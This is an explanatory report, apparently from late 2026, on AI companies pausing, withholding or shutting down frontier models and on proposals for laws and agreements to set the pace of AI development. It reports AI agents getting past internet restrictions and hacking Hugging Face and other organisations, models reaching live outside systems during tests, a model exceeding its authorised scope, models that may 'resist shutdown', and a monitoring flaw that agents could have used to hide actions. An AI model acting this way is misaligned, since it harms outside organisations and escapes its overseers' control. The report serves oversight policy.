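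Restricting internal use addresses a danger that arises when a developer's own employees use a model, out of customers' view. In July, OpenAI described a model that could pursue a goal for a long time. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their closed environment, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways out. Every employee who gives such a model a long task takes a small risk. OpenAI therefore paused internal work with Astra in August where it didn't meet the company's new controls, and Anthropic has more recently delayed the full internal deployment of one of its frontier models.

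Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capability research. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, which limits both the burden on the company and the effect of the wait. If the new model would double their pace, the wait sets them back seven days, because they spend 14 days on work that would have taken seven. Anthropic exempts research on alignment, security and safety, so the wait doesn't delay some staff at all.

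The wait would matter more if AI began to build its own successors very quickly. If each model had to help build the next, ten generations would take at least 140 days under Anthropic's rule, and at least 600 to 900 days under the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require. Global News attributes the difference between the two waits to commercial pressure. Amodei replies that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately working on the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

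### Withholding a release

In late September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up any revenue from the release but could keep developing the next version. Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to GPT-6.2 in his review of Anthropic's prospectus a few weeks later.

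Anthropic had held back Mythos for longer, from February to June. Amodei later wrote on X that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches, a blog about software engineering. A developer that withholds a model also has to keep other people from getting access to it. The blog notes that an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day in April when Anthropic announced it and called it too dangerous for the public.

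By 30 November Anthropic was again withholding some of its new frontier models from general release. According to Tech Trenches, it will hold them until its classifiers are better at blocking misuse.

Withholding a release wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents came from training runs for research models that OpenAI had never intended to release.

### Shutting down agents and withdrawing models

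An AI agent depends on at least two ordinary programs, one that runs the model and a harness that connects the model to its tools. If the operator stops either, the agent can't take any further action. But programs the agent has already started on other people's computers may keep running, and someone has to find and remove them separately.

OpenAI used a broad version of this switch on 20 July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that when OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down the container service used for training. Containers are separate software environments in which agents do their tasks. Shutting down the whole service also stopped unrelated training, but OpenAI didn't first have to work out which agents were responsible. Some of the training later resumed under tighter controls.

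In experiments, some models have tried to avoid shutdown, and Anthropic warned investors that its own models could "resist shutdown", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Withdrawing a hosted model is technically similar, as Anthropic showed when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with US export controls. A developer that withdraws a model can still continue training, use models internally and sell other models.

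The cost of withdrawing models depends on how good the alternatives are. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day. Withdrawing every model for a week would cost nearly $1.3 billion, and customers would have good reason to move to a rival. Withdrawing only the newest model would cost much less, because many customers would go back to the previous one.

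### The cases of 2026

| Date | Trigger | What the company stopped | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for the public | General release | About four months | Anthropic ended the hold in June |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research systems | The container service used for training | Varied | Some training resumed under tighter controls |
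| Summer, announced 18 August | Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Resumed after OpenAI strengthened its systems |
| Summer, announced 18 August | The same | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI started the run |
| Summer, announced 31 August | Anthropic's models reached outside systems during tests | Some security tests, and training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks for the training | Training resumed |
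| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gained internet access | Training, evaluation and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | Resumed 1 October with internet access barred for frontier training |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its authorised scope in tests | Public release | Indefinite | OpenAI shelved the release |
| November | Anthropic decided to raise its security and alignment standards | Start of its next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Due to start in January, unless Anthropic extends the delay |
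| Announced 30 November | Concern about recursive self-improvement | Use of each new frontier Anthropic model in capability research | 14 days per model | Still in force, as an experiment |
| Announced 30 November | Safeguards against misuse not yet good enough | General release of some newer Anthropic models | Open-ended | Still in force |

All ten pauses were partial. The September pause came closest to stopping all of one company's frontier work, and it was the shortest of those that have ended and whose length is known.

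### An agent has to be noticed first

A shutdown switch can't prevent harm that the operator doesn't know about. The Hugging Face attack took about two days, and OpenAI discovered its own role a week after the attack ended.

- In May and June, OpenAI began the training runs from which the agents came. It had switched off internet access in many of the environments, but agents found ways round the restriction.
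- From 11 to 13 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face. According to METR's independent investigation, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.
- Around 14 July, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and on 16 July it told the public.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and shut down the container service.
- On 21 July, OpenAI announced what had happened.

OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it started, later than the victim did, and cut the agents off in less than a day. Shutting the agents off faster would have made almost no difference, but an alarm on 11 July might have prevented most of the attack. Fortune reported that the same agents had also broken into four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

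Anthropic took longer to discover what its own models had done. On 30 July it announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, which its staff found by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. The earliest incident dated from April. NDTV reports that the prospectus describes four models that reached live outside systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A ten-hour session can start and finish between two daily checks. The models went unnoticed even though Anthropic found no evidence that they had tried to evade human oversight or work together.

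Google disclosed on 18 September, only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a security test in May. The public learned of this four months later, but Google may have known much sooner. A developer is also unlikely to stop an agent that it doesn't know is its own. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently attribute the attempts, according to KTVU.

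Monitoring has improved since July. OpenAI said its September exercise found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. It has also reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents that it had missed at the time.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but they hadn't verified the fixes. Outsiders still rely mainly on OpenAI's own tests for its claim that its monitors would notice an escape.

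### Short, partial and self-judged

Tech Trenches published the most detailed attack on Anthropic's pretraining delay. It points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or will see the day in January when training begins. Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Meanwhile, the company released its money-making products on schedule, with Claude Opus 5.5 coming out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down and Fable 5.2 ten days before the share sale.

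The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic filed it publicly on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, and said there that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something.

The prospectus also makes the delay look less generous. According to NDTV, it says the delay was meant to protect the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft, while Amodei's essay adds alignment as a reason. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) notes that such a model can take months and many millions of dollars to train, so a company has a strong commercial reason to stop a rival from stealing it. Securing the weights also improves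 safety, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Since the delay served both profit and safety, it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if the two conflicted.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. The release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in early November fits that suspicion but doesn't confirm it. Another reader replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone at the company would probably expose it. The risk of exposure is some protection against an outright lie, but it wouldn't help outsiders judge whether a run had been ready to start in November.

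Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped after the announcement, even as the company faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. The shares were up about 10% at one point that day. Part of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its stock indexes at the day's close. Investors also had little reason to react to the delay, because it was already in the prospectus.

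A longer stop might be very different. In the LessWrong scenario *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, Anthropic loses perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day during a serious pause. The figure is a guess, and no developer has paused long enough to test it.

Six weeks is long enough for some purposes, such as repairing a security system. Amodei calls it very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. If he is right, six weeks would make almost no difference to the main problem.

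### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

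Anthropic still has some duty to stop. The LessWrong scenario quotes the new policy as requiring the company, while it is ahead, to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a lead. It could therefore have to wait up to two months if it were two months ahead, but wouldn't have to wait if it were level with its rivals.

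The duty is weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If every developer adopted the same rule and none had a clear lead, all of them could go on without adequate safeguards and still comply with their policies. Anthropic also has to judge how far ahead it is without seeing its rivals' unreleased models. In June it made another conditional pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this pledge on the grounds that at least one rival never would.

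The case for the change is that a careful developer can do more good by continuing to build AI. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with invented numbers. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then Anthropic makes the outcome worse by stopping alone. The conclusion follows from these numbers, but it depends on the assumptions that Anthropic is safer and that its stopping wouldn't influence other developers. Staff at any frontier company could make the same argument by choosing numbers that favour their own company.

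Amodei thinks a company's example strongly influences other companies. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If pauses work the same way, a company that stops alone would sometimes persuade others to follow, which is a reason to keep a firm pledge.

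Anthropic has nevertheless delayed a training run since dropping the pledge. According to Amodei, no incident or credible fear of one prompted it. The delay counts against the simplest reading of the February change, that Anthropic would never again slow down to its own disadvantage. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own and is playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The delay is at least a small exception to that conclusion, though he could reply that any company would pause to improve its security.

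### What the companies answer, and what outsiders could check

OpenAI answers its critics by saying that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs hold themselves to similar standards. Events partly support this. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and a few weeks later Mowshowitz considered it clearly the best model available. Anthropic must have trained it before the pause began, so the pause didn't cause its success, but OpenAI lost 11 days in which it could have been working on a competing model.

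Anthropic was under the same pressure. A week after Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down, three sources said the company was considering releasing a new model before its IPO to counter Astra's success, according to *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Amodei says that stopping alone would be a mistake, but that Anthropic has accepted "costly delays" and will extend the current delay if its security and alignment aren't ready by January, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

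Companies set and judge their own pauses, as critics say. Anthropic told investors that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If that happened, the company might not recognise that it needed to stop.

Nobody can verify a pause at the moment, but companies could do something about it. A training run leaves records of which chips were busy, when and for which job. Anthropic already has outside evaluators inside the company, and METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October. Anthropic could tell such evaluators the planned start date of a run in advance and let them see the records afterwards. To check the 14-day rule, they would also need a log of the jobs that used the new model. They would then have to judge which jobs were safety research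 and which were meant to make future models more capable, and some research is both. Tech Trenches found no statement in Amodei's essay that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes such a log.

Amodei has made one larger promise. He believes people can build AI safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders come to believe, so an evaluator can't check it the way they could check a start date.

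Anthropic could probably afford to keep the promise for a while. It has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. At the end of June it had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Even if it earned nothing, that would cover two to three years of those payments, though not its other costs. It could last longer if it stopped training but kept selling its existing models. But if the race is as close as Amodei says, American rivals would overtake it within a few months.

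## Agreements between developers and orders from governments

Anthropic's delay did not slow Google. Between mid-October and 18 November 2026, Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 family, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them leads an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was already seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

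The delay may not slow Anthropic much either. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two or three days later if a developer puts off one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues. He thinks the model slightly understates this delay.

### Why each company races

Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is what company A gets, the second is what company B gets, and higher numbers are better.

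| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because a company that is certain its rival will slow down still does better by racing.

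Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes the same pressure in practice. Every week that a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

Now suppose that racing increases a danger to both companies, such as losing control of a superintelligence. Winning the race is then worth 2 instead of 4.

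| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by slowing down if B slows down, but still does better by racing if B races. Mutual slowing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one the companies end up with depends on whether they trust each other to slow down. If A thinks B will slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 3q to A on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so slowing down is better if q is more than one half.

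Trust is harder to achieve with more companies. Suppose a company benefits from slowing down only if all four of its rivals do too, and each rival has an independent 80% chance of slowing down. The chance that all four will is only 41%, so the company races, even though it thinks each rival will probably slow down.

A law can help even if the companies face the payoffs in the first table. If every company that races receives a penalty worth more than 1, each company does better by slowing down, whatever its rival does. If regulators catch only a quarter of the companies that break the rule, the penalty has to be worth more than 4. Without a law, a company could still punish a rival for racing by racing itself the following month, but it would have to know that the rival had raced, and companies can see each other's releases but not each other's training runs.

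### Whether stopping is infeasible

Amodei calls a stop infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Only the first reason is about feasibility, and the other two would apply even if every developer in the world stopped at once.

Mowshowitz reads the first reason as an objection to Anthropic or the United States pausing without China. That objection assumes nobody can hold China to a pause. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and suspects Amodei wouldn't. The answer matters because an enforceable agreement would remove an objection about rivals but not a belief that AI is safe enough to build.

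In June Anthropic described conditions under which a joint pause might work. It suggested "a global coordination mechanism", loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American reported that the leading labs would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think the call was genuine. Even if he is right, a joint pause under Anthropic's conditions would be difficult but not impossible.

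Lifland proposes that the United States pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei prefers to continue development at a slower pace while seeking cooperation with China. Lifland's plan gives up some of the American lead for a chance of an agreement, so it appeals more to people who think the lead is long or the danger is great.

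The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones to some extent, because Chinese developers would have worse algorithms to steal and less capable American models to distil, which means training their own models on the American models' answers.

### What would trigger a stop, and who would decide

In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows" what pacing means in practice. He argues that until someone defines it, opponents will attack things its supporters don't want, and supporters will promise benefits that might not follow.

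The table compares four proposals, including the four-part plan for American companies in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

| Proposal | What would trigger a stop | Who would decide | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Left open | Left open | Left open, though the letter asks the US government to support an international effort |
| Amodei's five principles, November 2026 | A much stronger model, an unacceptable risk, or a capability threshold crossed without better safeguards | The government and a qualified agency, using independent tests | The government, with powers to block training, internal use and release |
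| OpenAI's evolving limits, November 2026 | A capability threshold, based largely on perplexity, without sufficient safeguards | Not named | Not named |
| AI Futures Project's plan, August 2026 | Limits on computing, on the models used for research, or on estimated risk | The government, with outside measurements or risk assessors | The government, with auditors inside the companies |

#### The employees' letter and the state lawmakers

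The letter got wide support partly because it settled so little that people who want a long halt could sign it alongside people who want only the option of a short delay. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), it had 1,293 signatures by mid-September, including those of Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

In September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (New York State Assembly, 2026). The labs would keep working together until progress on safety and alignment had clearly overtaken the race for capability. This would leave the companies to judge their own progress.

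#### Amodei's five principles

The rules Amodei proposes would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would then test the model for biological, cybersecurity and national security dangers, and for loss of control. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors do.

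If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, its internal use or further training. This goes well beyond what Amodei proposed in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI to aircraft and asked for a power to block or reverse a model's deployment.

The fourth principle is the waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable, though it could use the model for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

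Lifland estimates that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, if it lasted throughout the period of rapid improvement, would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, he also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If the rule covers only large improvements, a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, unless the agency added the steps together.

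Under the fifth principle, an agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could train or deploy a model beyond a threshold only if it made matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei doesn't propose any values for the thresholds.

Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that the assessments and audits would constrain companies. Companies already test their models, and they can satisfy a reporting rule without changing their decisions. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept a separate one for its real decisions. He also says that evaluators haven't received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Since mid-October, however, Anthropic has let six METR researchers use its new models with privileges similar to its employees', according to Punto Informatico's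 *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026).

#### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor the model. OpenAI argues that shared standards would stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones, the problem described in the first table.

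OpenAI doesn't specify the perplexity at which the first threshold would apply, the minimum level of monitorability, or who would measure them, so the proposal can't yet stop anyone. Even with these details, a limit based on perplexity alone would miss gains from post-training, and OpenAI accepts that other evaluations would have to accompany it. If those evaluations could trigger a stop by themselves, the companies would have to agree on them as well.

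#### The AI Futures Project's plan

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation. The project offers four options for doing so and would generally start with the simplest.

- The government could order a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. They could keep selling existing models but couldn't train new ones.
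- It could require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. A company with a million chips would then have 50,000 left for improving its models.
- It could let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- It could set a maximum level of risk. Several outside assessors would each estimate the danger from a company's work over a coming period, and the company would have to keep the weighted average below the limit.

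Under the second option's publication rule, auditors don't have to decide which research is really about safety. A company that secretly used its safety chips to improve its models would pay the whole cost and then have to give the results to its competitors. Companies might still get round the customer rule, for example by having an outside firm generate training data for them, so the group would ban them from buying such data and from training on customers' data.

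The nine-month rule is similar to Amodei's waiting period but three to four and a half times as long. Sceptics should also object to it less than to other limits, because a company loses little by using an older model if AI gives researchers little help. If AI is about to speed up research dramatically, however, the rule slows research a great deal.

For the fourth option, the group gives an example in which each company's risk of causing a permanent loss of human control is limited to an average of 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of such a loss would be about 42% (1 − 0.99^54). The group notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It suggests such a high limit for AI because it puts the risk at 75% in the same example if companies proceed at full speed, and because it thinks the United States,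 acting alone, could reduce the risk only to about 40% while staying ahead of China.

#### Counting chips or judging safety

Amodei would rather block unsafe models than cap the computing power that companies use for research, while Lifland favours caps. Chips are easier to count than risks, but a cap also slows a company that has found a much safer method. A judgment of a model's safety takes such a method into account, but the company can dispute the judgment. Lifland thinks such disputes are unavoidable in the present state of the science.

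They also give officials more room for favouritism. The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on computing falls on every frontier company equally, whereas a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. In August the group called a well-run system based on risk its best guess at the ideal, but by December it argued that such a system was the wrong way to set the pace for now. Those views are compatible if nobody can yet run the system well.

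### Why the companies can't simply agree

In the United States, antitrust law makes it risky for AI labs to agree among themselves to pause. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals agree to hold back better products, their customers lose the benefit of competition, whatever the reason for the agreement.

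A safety motive may not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and left it to Congress to decide whether a field needed less competition. The comparison isn't exact, because AI developers could argue they were limiting one specific danger and would still compete on price and quality.

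Companies can reduce their antitrust risk by choosing what they agree on. A common method for measuring monitorability is much easier to defend than an agreement not to start training runs before a set date. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a plan, though its answer wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. Each company may decide on its own to slow down, and companies may lobby together for a law that slows them all. A call from state legislators for a joint framework doesn't protect the companies from federal antitrust claims.

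The closest thing to a common agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures might help a company notice that it should stop, but they don't limit how fast it may develop AI. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

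Google, Meta and Nvidia all signed, but they have taken different positions on slowing down. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing the day it appeared. Google then released its four Gemini 4 models. The release may be consistent with the endorsement, because Amodei had asked for coordination and Google may have seen no reason to slow down alone.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that employees of Google and Meta were among the signers of the July letter. But Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and gave Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security as an example, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company with that view can still behave carefully,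 but its rivals can't count on it to slow down when they do.

Nvidia sells the chips that other companies train on, so a slowdown would affect it differently from them. Data centres brought in $89 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to July, Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (2026). Nvidia would lose sales if a government cap on computing power for research led companies to buy fewer chips. It might lose very little if a rule moved the same chips from training to serving customers.

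### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect Anthropic wants rules because they would hurt its competitors more. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this reaction to Amodei's June proposals. David Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* called Amodei's fears of doom convenient for crushing the competition.

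In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That answers the claim that rules would ruin AI, but not the claim that they would protect its largest companies. Aviation, for example, thrives under strict safety rules, yet two companies make most of the world's large airliners.

A better answer is that the proposals would mainly restrict the largest and most advanced developers. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most start-ups would be exempt. The waiting period in Amodei's November plan would also affect the leading developer most,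 because it applies to models that are significantly more capable, and companies behind the frontier could use the wait to catch up.

Fixed costs would still favour the largest companies somewhat. If the audits cost $10 million a year, they would cost a company that had just reached the $500 million limit 2% of its revenue. Anthropic would pay about 0.015% of its revenue, at its third-quarter rate. That advantage seems too small to explain the proposals, especially since Anthropic would also be accepting that a government could halt its training.

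Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, makes an objection that is harder to answer. He says Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Amodei did address this in June, when he wanted to limit the government's power to four specific risks and protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In November he again asked for a well-defined administrative process. But a law that requires a fair process doesn't ensure that officials follow it, and by November the United States had already stopped a model without such a process.

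### The order against Fable 5 and the request about GPT-5.6

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave the more dangerous version, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

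The government ordered a restriction on foreigners, and Anthropic made a complete withdrawal because it couldn't comply in any other way. The order was an export-control measure, and American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which may be why it covered Anthropic's foreign staff. But the government didn't publish the order or state its legal basis, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the government's stated national security concerns as undefined.

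Officials cited a demonstrated method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It then trained a classifier to block the method, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

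In the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, by contrast, the government requested a delay but did not order one. Fortune wrote that officials had "forced" OpenAI to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers, after they decided that the model had abilities like those that had led to the action against Anthropic. Perez found that the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024 with a federal AI safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI complied under protest and released the model in July. "Forced" may still be a fairly accurate word, because OpenAI had just seen the government act against Anthropic over similar abilities.

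Both cases concerned access to finished models. As far as Anthropic's account of the order shows, neither company had to stop training or destroy a model. But the episode shows that the US government can get a leading model off the market within hours, at least if the company complies.

### Who can order a stop now

Congress hasn't given any agency a general power to stop an AI model. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed a week before the action against Fable, doesn't specify who may halt a deployment. Its section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers, but a prosecution comes after the damage and may take years.

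Perez finds that state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure, but give no one the power to interrupt a system. Amodei describes the three that Anthropic supported, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, as transparency laws. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closest to providing a power to interrupt. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

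The European Union has a clearer power under Article 93 of its AI Act. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can first evaluate the model itself. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion if the company earned its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion in every quarter of a year.

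That power covers the European market. The act generally exempts research and development that a company does before putting a model on the market, so the Commission couldn't easily halt a training run in Texas. A company could also comply by withdrawing its model from Europe and continuing elsewhere. The act's better-known "stop button" rule covers high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine and hiring, and does not apply to every powerful model. The EU has postponed the duties for those systems until at least December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

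Courts can also order a company to stop. Plaintiffs have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop the development of AI, according to a headline on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Before issuing an urgent order, an American judge would usually want evidence that the plaintiffs were likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair. Predictions of catastrophe that experts dispute might not meet that standard until harm had begun.

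Legislators have proposed stronger powers. A member of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported. According to Punto Informatico, a federal law may be more likely once Democrats control Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

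Legal authority alone may not be enough. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that the system was not stopped in about 80% of them. Where someone could have stopped it but didn't, they mostly lacked legal or institutional authority in cases of economic and societal harm, and mostly lacked the technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. The two models came from different companies and followed rules that he fixed in advance, but reported incidents are not a random sample, so the 80% is a rough guide at best.

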